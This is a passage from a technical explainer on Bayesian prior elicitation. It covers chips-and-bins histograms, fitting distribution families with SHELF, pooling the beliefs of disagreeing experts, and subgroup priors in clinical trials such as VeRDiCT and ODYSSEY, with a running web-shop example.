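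Ren and colleagues reanalysed four studies of drugs for severe ulcerative colitis, in which the outcome was surgery to remove the colon within three months. A common "vague" prior makes every $\tau$ from 0 to 5 equally likely. At $\tau = 5$ the largest effect would be more than 300 million times the smallest. With this prior, ciclosporin was estimated to multiply the odds of surgery by 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 1.46, which includes a harmful effect. With the elicited prior, the estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.47. Both analyses used the same data, so the difference came entirely from the prior. The elicited prior used Ren's own judgements, given as an illustration. The comparison shows that a rough limit on the range can make an analysis usable, but it doesn't show that this particular limit was right.

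The same arithmetic works for the spread of individual cases, where the standard deviation is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles divided by 3.92. This is quick and avoids questions about intervals and shares, but the answer depends heavily on what the expert means by a range. If the expert pictures the extremes of five cases, the range averages only 2.3 standard deviations, and dividing it by 3.92 makes the spread about 40 per cent too small. The translator meant his limits of 5 and 70 minutes to contain practically every page, so dividing the distance between them by 3.92 gives too large a spread, 16.6 minutes, which is far above anything he accepted later. Dividing it by 6, as if each limit lay three standard deviations from the middle, gives 10.8 minutes, almost exactly the centre of his final prior.

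## Physicians drawing histograms: choosing the shape of the prior

The translator gave percentiles, and Alhussain and Oakley chose the family of distributions to fit to them. An expert can also draw the prior, which shows the facilitator its shape before any fitting. *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms* (Thall, Ursino and colleagues, 2017) used histograms drawn by 17 physicians for a French trial of two drugs for idiopathic nephrotic syndrome, a childhood kidney disease. The trial had only 70 patients, too few to settle the comparison without other information.

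The usual drug, cyclophosphamide, can damage the bone marrow and the gonads. Mycophenolate mofetil (MMF) is safer, so physicians would prefer MMF if it worked about as well. For each drug, the parameter was the response probability, the share of treated children who would go 24 months without a relapse. If a response counts as 1 and a relapse as 0, this share is the feature mean.

### Twenty stickers for each drug

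At a planning meeting, the statisticians explained Bayes' rule using the example of a patient with chest pain. A physician might think pneumonia 60 per cent likely at first, and 95 per cent likely after an X-ray and an electrocardiogram. Each physician then received a questionnaire by post with 40 stickers, 20 for each drug. The questionnaire divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into 20 bins, each about five points wide. Each sticker stood for a probability of 5 per cent, so six stickers in the bin from 51 to 55 meant a 30 per cent chance that the true response probability was in that range.

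This is the *chips-and-bins* or *roulette* method. Mikkola and colleagues trace it to a 1987 paper by Gore and cite an experiment with 12 people that supported its feasibility, validity and reliability. According to *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017), experts find the method more intuitive than giving quartiles.

The choice of bins can influence the answers, however, because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on a training course how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7 per cent when it was one category. When he split it in two, the parts added up to 10.4 per cent, though the sample was small. Twenty stickers are also too coarse to describe the tails, since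 a physician who leaves a bin empty may think the values in it are impossible or 2 per cent likely.

Thall and colleagues fitted a *beta distribution* to each histogram. The beta covers the values between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. They describe it by its mean $\mu$ and a precision $\gamma$, which here is not one divided by the variance. The variance is instead

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{1+\gamma}.$$

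The computer looks for the $\mu$ and $\gamma$ that minimise

$$\sum_{r=1}^{20}\big\{P(\text{bin } r \mid \mu, \gamma) - h_r\big\}^2,$$

where $h_r$ is the share of stickers in bin $r$. Suppose a physician puts 1, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 and 1 stickers in seven neighbouring bins, with the six in the bin from 51 to 55. The best-fitting beta then has a mean of about 0.53 and a precision of about 50. It also gives a response probability above 70 per cent a chance of roughly half a per cent, although the physician put no sticker there.

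The precision of a beta prior can be read as a number of patients, so a physician whose prior has a precision of 50 claims to know as much about the drug as one would learn from treating 50 children with it. The fitted precisions varied widely, but most were between 30 and 70. By comparison, the trial would treat only about 35 children with each drug. Some physicians used fewer than 20 stickers, and Thall and colleagues rescaled those histograms to add up to one. On average, the physicians expected MMF to work better, but they disagreed considerably.

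### From 17 histograms to one prior

One physician's opinions about the two drugs are probably related, so Thall and colleagues add the same random shift to both of the physician's estimates on the log-odds scale. The shift has a standard deviation of about 0.63, enough to turn a response probability of 50 per cent into 35 or 65. Since no physician gave a number for it, Thall and colleagues estimated it from the variation among the fitted priors, after allowing for the physicians' experience, patient numbers and training in trial methods. The shift makes the prior for each drug much wider than the stickers alone would, but it changes the difference between the drugs far less.

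The overall prior is a *mixture*, a weighted average of the 17 physicians' densities:

$$p(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{17} w_k\, p_k(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the response probabilities for cyclophosphamide and MMF, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. The result had two peaks. A second version predicted each physician's prior from their experience and training instead of keeping each histogram's centre, and this gave a smoother surface.

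Thall and colleagues tried three sets of weights: equal weights, weights based on the physicians' backgrounds, and weights based on how closely each physician's estimates agreed with the trial's results. The last set uses the data twice, to choose the prior and then to update it. The choice of weights hardly affected the results in simulations, so they recommend equal weights.

The physicians' optimism about MMF mattered much more. In one set of simulated trials, the true response probabilities were 40 per cent for cyclophosphamide and 20 per cent for MMF. With equal weights, the typical posterior medians were 35 and 27 per cent, so the prior more than halved the difference. The posterior probability that MMF was at most five points worse was typically 39 per cent, although the true difference was 20 points. A rough calculation from the data alone puts this probability at 8 or 9 per cent.

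Thall and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the analysis with weaker and less optimistic priors. In a simulated trial, 14 of 35 patients responded to cyclophosphamide and 16 of 35 to MMF. The full prior gave a 92 per cent chance that MMF was at most five points worse, and removing the expected advantage of MMF lowered this to 77 per cent. According to *bayprior*, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials also calls for companies to show that their conclusions hold under other priors.

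### Three priors with the same quartiles

Response probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the beta distribution is an easy choice. For the web shop's average age, no family is as obvious. Suppose the marketing expert gives a median of 18 years and quartiles of 17 and 19. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.48 matches all three answers, but so does a flat, or *uniform*, distribution from 16 to 20.

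A third candidate is the *Student t*, which looks like the normal near its centre but has heavier tails. The fewer its degrees of freedom, the heavier its tails. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.31, it also matches the three answers.

The last two columns of the table suppose that the first 25 customers then average 26 years, with a feature spread of 5.

| Prior | Prior width | Chance the mean exceeds 20 | Chance it exceeds 22 | Posterior mean (standard deviation) | Marginal likelihood (density at 26) |
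|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 16 to 20 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 (0.15) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Normal | 1.48 | 8.9% | 0.35% | 23.5 (0.83) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.26 | 11% | 2.8% | 25.5 (1.03) | 0.0018 |

The uniform prior gives the worst answer and the smallest posterior standard deviation. The prior is zero above 20, so the posterior is zero there too, whatever the customers' ages are. More data only push the posterior closer to 20. With 2,500 customers whose average age is 26, the posterior mean would be 20.0 with a standard deviation below 0.002. An expert should therefore use a uniform prior only if values outside its limits are impossible, which is not true of an average age of 20.5.

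The normal prior gives an estimate of 23.5, between the expert's guess and the data. The t prior keeps the estimate close to the data because its heavy tails allow for a large error by the expert. It also makes the observed average about 180 times as probable as the normal prior does, which would matter if the shop were comparing this campaign with other explanations. But the t prior also keeps the estimate close to bad data. If a broken registration form caused the average of 26, the normal prior's estimate would be nearer the truth.

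### Skewed, bounded and two-peaked beliefs

All three priors are symmetric, but many beliefs are skewed. In the software guide *Getting Started with SHELF*, one expert gives a median of 35 per cent for a candidate's share of the vote, with quartiles of 30 and 50. The upper quartile is three times as far from the median as the lower one, so no normal distribution fits. The marketing expert might similarly believe that the average age could hardly fall below 16 but could be well above 20 if parents do the buying. A lognormal or gamma distribution that starts at a lower limit would suit this kind of belief, as would a *skew-normal*, which is a normal distribution with an extra parameter for skewness.

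Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials. They note that experts often think their answer must be symmetric because they saw so many normal distributions in their statistical training. To avoid this, a facilitator can include a lopsided histogram in the practice examples.

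Shares and probabilities need a shape with limits at both ends, such as the beta. Software can get this wrong. The *bayprior* paper takes a prior for a response probability, centred at 0.35 with a width of 0.10, and mixes in a vague prior with a weight of 20 per cent. The vague prior sensibly protects the analysis if the expert is badly wrong. But the paper gives the mixture a standard deviation of 0.456, which implies that the vague prior has a standard deviation of about 1. No distribution confined to values between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5, so much of the vague prior must lie on impossible response probabilities.

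A single expert may also have a two-peaked belief. Suppose the marketing expert expects an average age of 18 if the campaign's videos spread among teenagers and 26 if they do not. The facilitator should then ask for the probability that the videos spread and a separate prior for each outcome. A mixture of the two priors represents this belief better than a single normal prior centred at 22.

### What software can and cannot choose

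SHELF's software fits several families of distributions to an expert's answers and compares them. For each family, according to R Documentation's *fitdist {SHELF}*, it finds the parameters that minimise the squared differences between the expert's probabilities and those of the fitted distribution. With no limits set, the candidates include the normal and the t. A lower limit adds the gamma, lognormal and log-t (a distribution whose logarithm follows a t), and limits at both ends add a beta scaled to fit between them. The MATCH project's online *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool* accepts chips or quartiles and offers a similar list, with a button that selects the best fit.

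The best fit often means little. The normal and the t both reproduce the quartiles of 17 and 19 exactly, so both have zero error and the fit gives no reason to prefer either. The software doesn't estimate the t's degrees of freedom, which stay at 3 unless the user changes them. With only three answers, the software will probably choose the skew-normal, because that distribution has three parameters to adjust. Oakley added the skew-normal in May 2024, according to the change log on R-universe, so the same three answers could have different best fits in older and newer versions.

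A distribution that fits slightly worse can be the better choice if it keeps to the possible range of values. In the *Getting Started* example, two experts agree on a median of 30 per cent for the vote share, with quartiles of 25 and 40. The log-t fits best, but the guide suggests that the beta may be preferable because it stays between 0 and 100. The fitted beta gives a 28 per cent chance of a share below 25, instead of the 25 per cent the experts stated. It also gives a 5 per cent chance of a share below 15.2. The experts said nothing about such low values, so the facilitator needs to ask whether they agree.

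For the web shop, the facilitator could ask, "Is the chance of an average above 22 nearer 1 in 290 or 1 in 36?" The first figure comes from the normal and the second from the t. People find such questions hard. When O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport and give an upper limit for the journey time, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95 per cent sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. An expert's choice between 1 in 290 and 1 in 36 may therefore be little more than a guess, but the expert can at least reject a tail that looks absurd. If both tails look reasonable, the analyst can run the calculation with each and see whether the conclusion changes.

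Morgan and colleagues found that only one of the 41 publications reported comparing several distributions, although SHELF recommends it. Teams often seem to have kept a poorly fitting distribution because it was mathematically convenient.

### Averaging two experts who disagree

Disagreement between experts can also change the shape of the prior. Suppose one marketing expert gives the average age a normal prior with location 18 and width 1, while another gives location 26 and width 1. The simplest way to combine them is a *linear pool*, the weighted average of densities that Thall and colleagues used. The *bayprior* paper gives its mean and variance:

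$$\text{mean} = \sum_k w_k m_k, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_k w_k\,(s_k^2 + m_k^2) - \text{mean}^2.$$

Here $m_k$ and $s_k$ are each expert's prior location and width. With equal weights the mean is 22 and the variance is $\tfrac12(1+18^2) + \tfrac12(1+26^2) - 22^2 = 17$, so the standard deviation is 4.1 years. The pooled prior has two narrow peaks, at 18 and 26, with almost no probability between them, but its mean and standard deviation alone would suggest a single wide prior centred at 22.

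The other common formula is the *logarithmic pool*, which takes a weighted geometric average of the densities and rescales it. The table compares the two pools with a single wide normal prior.

| Combined prior | Location | Width | Chance the mean is between 21 and 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 22 | 4.1 | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 22 | 1 | 68% |
| Single normal prior | 22 | 4.1 | 19% |

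The logarithmic pool can put most of its probability near a value that both experts considered nearly impossible. It also gives zero probability to any value that even one expert has ruled out, so a single expert with a uniform prior can overrule everyone else on values outside that prior's range.

The linear pool can also produce a strange posterior. If the first 25 customers average 22 years, the posterior has peaks at 20 and 24, and its density at 22 is only about 1/27 of its density at either peak. The single wide prior would give a posterior mean of 22 with a standard deviation of about 1. The linear pool is right if one of the experts must be nearly correct. If both could be wrong, each expert's prior is too narrow, and the facilitator should have them reconsider their priors before averaging them.

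A summary that gives only the pool's mean and standard deviation hides this problem. Two equally weighted normal priors with the same standard deviation produce separate peaks when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The *bayprior* software measures how much two priors overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and two such priors centred exactly two standard deviations apart score 0.61. The two marketing experts' priors score 0.0003. The software's author advises reporting the disagreement separately when the overlap is low.

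### Test questions and group discussion

Averaging gives all experts equal weight unless the analyst has grounds for unequal weights. Cooke's *classical method* derives the weights from the experts' answers to *seed questions*, whose true answers only the facilitator knows. SHELF instead brings the experts together to agree on a distribution. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) used both methods with the same three experts while planning a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The trial was to find out whether the new test could detect the disease in patients whom the current test would not identify until six months later.

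The experts were neurologists and neurophysiologists involved in developing and studying the new test. Working alone, each gave limits, quartiles and a median for five probabilities needed to plan the trial. Each did the same for ten seed questions about how common the disease is and how doctors diagnose it. They later met and answered all the questions again as a group.

The classical method multiplies an expert's calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower distributions. An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. When experts give quartiles, a perfectly calibrated expert should have, on average, a quarter of the true answers in each of the four ranges. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would, by chance, deviate from this even split at least as much as the expert being scored. For ten questions,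 true answers split 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the four ranges give a score of 0.94. If one more answer falls in each outer range and one fewer in each inner range, the split is 4, 1, 1 and 4 and the score drops to 0.28.

Williams and colleagues' experts received weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. The first expert had given very different answers from the others to four questions that asked for a number of people out of 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those questions, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, giving the first expert the most influence. Williams and colleagues suspect the scale caused the difference in answers, because the experts' views moved closer once they talked. They also cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

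The next table shows how well each expert and each method predicted the answers to the seed questions. For the classical method, Williams and colleagues predicted each answer using weights from the other nine questions. The logarithmic and quadratic scores reward a distribution for giving high density to the true answer.

| Source of the distribution | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Squared error of the median (lower is better) |
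|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.64 | 34.9 | 18.8 |
| Classical method | 0.50 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Expert 3 | 0.29 | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.19 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Expert 1 | 0.18 | 48.5 | 2,939.8 |

Combining the experts improved most of the scores, though the equal-weight median was slightly less accurate than Expert 3's. The classical method had the most accurate medians, and SHELF had the best scores for the whole distribution. Ten questions and three people are too few for a firm ranking. SHELF also had an advantage because the group was answering each question for the second time, with facilitators there to explain it. On two questions every expert and every combination overestimated the answer, and weighting the experts differently could not have corrected this because all three had made the same error.

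The priors for the trial itself differed in shape. Equal weighting produced two peaks for all three probabilities concerning the new test. For patients whom the current test would identify only after six months, the pooled prior peaked at detection rates near 80 and 100 per cent, with a gap around 90. Williams and colleagues could see no medical reason for this gap. In the meeting, the experts with lower estimates raised them after hearing a colleague's reasoning about the different types of the disease, and the group agreed on a prior with a single peak.

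In SHELF, the group judges what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the discussion, which is easier than getting everyone to hold the same opinion. O'Hagan points out that a mathematical pool is no one's belief, but he doubts that a compromise is really a group's belief either. A senior or forceful member may dominate the discussion, and the wish to agree can make the consensus overconfident. The SHELF distributions were generally narrower than the pools, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge could reflect either shared knowledge or overconfidence. Two of the three experts had also helped write the funding application for the trial, and neither averaging nor discussion removes a hope that all the experts share.

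### Pooling when few experts have seen the disease

The prior has the most influence in rare diseases, where experts have the least experience. Fourteen of the 41 publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed concerned such diseases. Specialists who have each seen only a few patients, perhaps with different symptoms, may disagree widely. Pooling their beliefs with equal weights then gives a wide prior, and a small trial cannot add enough data to make up for it. Unequal weights could give a narrower prior, but seed questions are harder to write when little is known about the disease.

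Eight of these 14 publications used group agreement, the most common approach among them. In the whole set, 17 publications used mathematical pooling and 12 used group agreement. Some teams divide the experts into optimists and pessimists and keep two priors, which preserves the disagreement but can lead to conflicting conclusions. Morgan and colleagues found no method adapted to rare diseases.

One such group considered the same two drugs as Thall and colleagues' physicians, for childhood polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion* describes how 15 experts from across the European Union and Turkey met and agreed that the most likely remission rates within six months were 74 per cent with cyclophosphamide and 71 per cent with MMF. The planned trial had only 40 patients. To form the prior, the organisers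 combined the experts' opinions with unpublished results from a trial of the two drugs in a related disease.

Morgan and colleagues prefer live interviews, by video if necessary, to questionnaires that experts complete alone, because people sometimes answer these on the wrong scale. The nephrotic syndrome physicians completed their histograms by post. If a physician used only 17 of the 20 stickers, for example, rescaling the histogram treated the missing three as if they were distributed like the other 17. A facilitator on the telephone could have asked the physician where to put them.

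## Two heart trials: beliefs about subgroups

The physicians in Thall and colleagues' trial gave one prior per drug for all the children, but an event may affect some groups more than others, as with the competitor's offer to the web shop's young customers. Medical statisticians have studied beliefs about such differences because doctors want to know whether a treatment helps some patients more than others, and most trials are too small to tell.

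*Integrating expert opinions with clinical trial data to analyse low-powered subgroup analyses* (Thirard, Ascione and colleagues, 2020) describes one such trial, VeRDiCT, in diabetic patients having coronary bypass surgery. About half received volume replacement therapy (VRT) before the operation, and the outcome was the time until a patient was fit to leave hospital. The team wanted to compare the effect of VRT between patients at low and high risk of kidney failure, and between patients who took only tablets for their diabetes and those who took insulin. Detecting an overall effect required about 170 patients. Recruiting that many for each subgroup would have taken more than four extra years.

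### Two direct questions and a conditional one

Six heart surgeons and an anaesthetist from the British trial site answered a questionnaire face to face before the results were known. It asked how many patients in 100 would be fit for discharge within six days, the median stay at their hospital. For each number, the clinicians gave a most likely value and the lowest and highest plausible values, which Thirard and colleagues treated as the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

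Each clinician gave one such answer for patients with the milder condition and another for those with the more severe one, assuming that both groups received VRT. The clinicians were also asked how their answer for the severe group would change if VRT had no effect in the milder group, and how it would change if VRT had a stated benefit there, such as raising the number of low-risk patients fit within six days from 60 to 70.

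The statisticians converted these answers into *hazard ratios*. The hazard is the rate at which patients who are still unfit become fit for discharge, so a ratio above 1 means that VRT speeds recovery. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of patients fit by day six with and without VRT, then

$$\log(HR) = \log\!\left[\frac{\log(1-p_1)}{\log(1-p_2)}\right].$$

A rise from 60 to 70 per cent gives a hazard ratio of 1.31, whose logarithm is 0.27.

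The logarithm of the hazard ratio is $\theta_1$ in the milder group and $\theta_2$ in the severe group. The *interaction* is the difference $\theta_2 - \theta_1$. An expert who expects VRT to work equally well in both groups would centre the prior for the interaction at zero.

The conditional question shows how far the two beliefs depend on each other. As a made-up example, take a clinician whose estimate of $\theta_2$ is 0.10 if VRT does nothing for low-risk patients and 0.24 if $\theta_1$ is 0.27. The slope is $b = (0.24 - 0.10)/0.27 \approx 0.5$, so news about low-risk patients would move this clinician's estimate for high-risk patients about half as far. The covariance of the two effects is $b$ times the variance of $\theta_1$, and the variance of $\theta_2$ has two parts:

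$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta_1).$$

The first part is the doubt that would remain if the clinician knew $\theta_1$, and the second is doubt carried over from $\theta_1$.

### What the trial data changed

Every clinician except expert A thought VRT was at least as good as usual care in every subgroup, and the group as a whole expected the sicker patients to benefit most. Thirard and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each clinician's answers and combined the seven distributions in a linear pool. The table gives the hazard ratios for the kidney-risk subgroups, with 95 per cent intervals.

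| Source of the estimate | Low kidney risk | High kidney risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' pooled prior | 1.07 (0.88–1.30) | 1.20 (0.95–1.51) |
| Trial data alone | 1.14 (0.63–2.08) | 0.95 (0.45–1.98) |
| Data with the full expert prior | 1.07 (0.89–1.29) | 1.18 (0.96–1.45) |
| Data with the experts' prior for the interaction only | 1.01 (0.63–1.63) | 1.12 (0.68–1.83) |
| The same, with the interaction centred at zero | 1.07 (0.66–1.73) | 1.06 (0.64–1.72) |

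The data hardly change the full expert prior. Judging by the widths of the intervals, it contains about nine times as much information about low-risk patients as the trial's data on 75 of them. A single expert's prior can be stronger still. With expert A's prior alone, the probability that VRT helps is 5 per cent for low-risk patients and 15 per cent for high-risk ones. With either E's or F's alone, it is 100 per cent for both groups. The interval for low-risk patients based on F's prior runs only from 1.14 to 1.30, which implies that the prior is as informative as data on roughly 6,000 patients. It is hard to see how one clinician could know that much about such a specialised treatment.

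Thirard and colleagues therefore chose a more cautious main analysis, which uses the experts' prior for the interaction but a nearly flat one for the average effect. The data then determine how well VRT works overall, and the experts influence how the benefit divides between the groups. The resulting estimate for low-risk patients, 1.01, is oddly lower than both the experts' 1.07 and the trial's 1.14, because the experts thought this group would benefit less than average and the data had put the average at about 1.07.

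The intervals are narrower than those from the data alone, by about a fifth for low-risk patients and a third for high-risk ones on the logarithmic scale. But the trial contributed almost nothing to the combined estimate of the interaction, which mainly reflects the clinicians' opinion. The clinicians expected the hazard ratio to be 1.12 times as high in high-risk patients as in low-risk ones. The estimate was 0.83 from the data alone and 1.11 from the combined analysis. In the main analysis, VRT had a 52 per cent chance of helping low-risk patients and a 67 per cent chance of helping high-risk ones, and Thirard and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence of a benefit. The results for the diabetes subgroups were much the same.

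*Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (Panaro, Röver and Friede, 2026) explains why trials estimate interactions so imprecisely. If a share $p$ of the patients belongs to one subgroup, the standard error of the interaction is about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times that of the overall effect. For two equal subgroups the factor is 2, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many patients. If one subgroup contains only a tenth of the patients, it takes about eleven times as many.

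The clinicians' answers to the direct question were also inconsistent with their answers to the conditional one. Thirard and colleagues had centred the prior for the sicker patients on the direct answers. When they calculated the centre from the conditional answers instead, the final estimates for the two subgroups became 1.05 and 1.06, and the difference between them almost disappeared. They prefer the direct answers because these need less manipulation. That is reasonable, but a facilitator who noticed the inconsistency during the interview could have shown it to the clinician and asked which answer to keep.

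### CHARM, where the priors changed little

Thirard and colleagues took their covariance formulas from *Eliciting and using expert opinions about influence of patient characteristics* (White, Pocock and Wang, 2005), which reports interactions elicited from experts for three trials of the heart-failure drug candesartan. Each trial enrolled a different group of patients (*Pharmacogenomic study of heart failure and candesartan response from the CHARM programme*). Two enrolled people whose hearts pumped weakly, one in patients who could not tolerate ACE inhibitors (another type of heart drug) and the other in patients already taking them. The third enrolled people whose hearts pumped out more than 40 per cent of their blood with each beat.

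Experts find it hard to judge an interaction directly because nobody can observe one in a single patient. According to Morgan and colleagues, White and colleagues suggested asking for a plausible size of the treatment effect and for the probability of a *qualitative* interaction, in which the drug helps one group and harms another. These answers could determine the width of a prior. To use made-up numbers, suppose the drug's benefit in one group is 0.20 on the log scale and the expert sees a 5 per cent chance that it harms another group. If the prior for the difference in effect between the groups is normal and centred at zero, its standard deviation must be $0.20/1.645 \approx 0.12$.

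The priors made almost no difference to the CHARM results. White and colleagues found that the posterior means were very close to the estimates from each trial alone. Thirard and colleagues point out that each CHARM trial was large enough to be analysed on its own. Two of the three had 2,548 and 3,025 patients, whereas VeRDiCT's high-risk subgroup had 45.

White and colleagues expected that within a single trial, each subgroup's estimate would usually move from the value given by its own data towards the result for all patients. VeRDiCT's estimates did so when the prior for the interaction was centred at zero. When it was centred at the experts' value, the estimates moved past the overall result, because the group the experts expected to benefit more was not the one that did so in the data. An analyst should therefore centre the prior at zero if its only purpose is to stabilise the estimates,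 but not if they believe the experts know which group will respond.

The experts in both heart studies stated beliefs about differences in a treatment's effect, not about the distribution of a feature. VeRDiCT's clinicians estimated the share of patients who would recover within six days, but the statisticians used that share only to calculate an effect, and nobody asked how widely recovery times vary. The marketing expert, by contrast, has to supply the average and the spread in each customer group, and perhaps the size of the groups. The shop also has no control group, since a competitor's offer reaches everyone at the same time. The trials' way of linking beliefs about two groups does carry over to the shop.

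### Three ways to state subgroup beliefs

The expert can state a separate prior for each group, as VeRDiCT's clinicians did in the two direct questions. This suits an expert who knows each group well. But separate priors don't specify whether the expert's errors about the groups are related, and software usually treats the priors as independent.

An expert can also state a baseline and a difference from it, which is a relative estimate like KURIT's. The marketing expert might say that other customers will average 8 visits, give or take 1, and that young customers will average 4 fewer, give or take half a visit. The prior for young customers then has location 4 and width $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.1$.

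In *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*, Turner, Turkova and colleagues (2022) used this form for ODYSSEY, a trial of HIV treatment with 707 older children and only 85 younger ones. They interviewed 13 specialists and asked each to imagine that the new drug was known to lower the failure rate in older children by 5 percentage points. The specialists then said how low or how high the true difference in younger children would have to be to surprise them, and how likely it was to lie between those two values. They also answered assuming that the drug made no difference in older children, which they found harder to imagine.

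Finally, the specialists chose how much weight the older children's results should have in the estimate for the younger ones. If $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard errors for older and younger children and $\sigma_\delta$ is the prior width for the difference, this weight is

$$\frac{1/(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_\delta^2)}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_\delta^2)}.$$

If the specialists had no doubt about the difference, the weight would be about 90 per cent, which is the older children's share of the sample. The median choice was 78 per cent, which corresponds to a prior width of about 3.5 percentage points. A spreadsheet showed the specialists which range corresponded to each weight, so they could use one to correct the other. One specialist trusted the original range more and asked Turner and colleagues to use it.

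At this weight, the older children count as 301 extra patients in the younger group. The planned analysis then had an 84 per cent chance of ruling out a failure rate more than 10 percentage points worse than with standard treatment, compared with 20 per cent for the 85 younger children alone. The specialists expected the younger children to benefit slightly more, but Turner and colleagues centred the difference at zero because they wanted the specialists' opinions to determine how much each group's data informed the other group's results, without shifting the estimate.

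A *hierarchical* prior treats the group means as draws from a common distribution, $\theta_g \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between groups. Panaro and colleagues explain that all groups share one mean when $\tau = 0$, which is complete pooling, and that each group is estimated separately as $\tau$ grows without limit. Suppose the web shop sells in ten countries averaging 8 visits, with a $\tau$ of 1 and a standard deviation of 4 among customers within each country. If 16 customers in one country average 12 visits, their average has a standard error of 1, so the estimate for that country is 10, halfway between 8 and 12. With 400 customers, the estimate would be 11.8.

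This works well for many similar groups but poorly for the competitor's offer. Turner and colleagues rejected it for ODYSSEY because the variation between groups cannot be estimated from only two groups, and the shop also has only two, young customers and others. An expert could supply $\tau$, but the prior would still treat the groups as interchangeable, even though the expert knows which one the offer is aimed at. A baseline plus a difference can express that knowledge.

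Panaro and colleagues also provide some indirect support for stating differences. In more than 3,000 sets of medical trials, the difference in effect between subgroups (the interaction) varied much less from trial to trial than the overall effect did. For odds ratios, the half-normal distribution that summarises this variation has a scale of 0.07 for the interaction and 0.4 for the overall effect. If marketing events behave similarly, what an expert learned about the difference between young and old customers in one campaign may apply to the next, even when the overall response does not. However, marketing is very different from medicine, and at least half of these sets contained only two trials, too few to learn much about variation.

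### From the groups to the whole

Experts may know about young customers while the shop's alarm watches the average over everyone, so somebody has to translate one into the other. The formulas are those of the linear pool, rearranged, with customer groups in place of experts. If group $g$ has share $w_g$, mean $m_g$ and spread $\sigma_g$, the overall mean $m$ and overall variance are

$$m = \sum_g w_g m_g, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_g w_g \sigma_g^2 + \sum_g w_g (m_g - m)^2.$$

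The first sum in the variance measures variation within the groups, and the second measures variation between their means. These formulas hold for any distribution, including skewed counts such as page visits.

Forty per cent of the shop's customers are young, and they average 10 visits. The other 60 per cent average 8, and both groups have a spread of 4. The overall mean is $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 8 = 8.8$ and the variance is $16 + 0.96$, so the overall spread is 4.12. The competitor's offer cuts the young customers' mean to 4, so the overall mean falls to 6.4 and the variance rises to $16 + 3.84$, a spread of 4.45. The table compares this with an event that makes half of the young customers leave, which reduces their share to 25 per cent.

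| Situation | Young share | Young mean | Overall mean | Overall spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 40% | 10 | 8.8 | 4.12 |
| Young customers visit less | 40% | 4 | 6.4 | 4.45 |
| Half of the young customers leave | 25% | 10 | 8.5 | 4.09 |
| Half leave and the rest visit less | 25% | 4 | 7.0 | 4.36 |

A change in shares alone cannot take the overall mean below 8, the mean of the less active group, so an average of 6.4 proves that behaviour has changed in at least one group. In the last row, the overall mean is 7.0. An expert who correctly predicted a young mean of 4 but forgot that some young customers would leave would have expected 6.4, so the facilitator should ask about shares separately. If the shop's records include only people who visited at least once, a young customer who stops visiting disappears from the group instead of lowering its average, and a change in behaviour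 looks like a change in shares.

The overall spread doesn't always grow with the size of the event. If the young mean had fallen to 6, the groups would again have been two visits apart and the spread would still have been 4.12. The increase in overall spread also depends on the young customers' own spread staying at 4. People who visit less often usually differ by fewer visits, and if the young customers' spread fell in proportion to their mean, to 1.6, the overall spread would fall to 3.80. An expert who says only that "customers will become more varied" may therefore be wrong about the overall spread even if the gap between the groups widens as expected.

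The shop would need data on many customers to tell from the overall distribution whether only young customers had cut their visits. If every customer made 2.4 fewer visits, the overall mean would also be 6.4, but the spread would stay at 4.12 instead of rising to 4.45. Telling those two spreads apart takes roughly 340 customers, even if the number of visits is normally distributed. Ten young customers are enough to show that their own average has fallen from 10 to about 4, so the shop should record the groups separately if it can.

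### When the errors are shared

The expert's doubts have to be combined too. Let the prior width be 1 visit for each group's mean, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the expert's two errors. The overall mean then has variance

$$0.4^2 + 0.6^2 + 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times \rho = 0.52 + 0.48\rho,$$

and the difference between the group means has variance $2 - 2\rho$.

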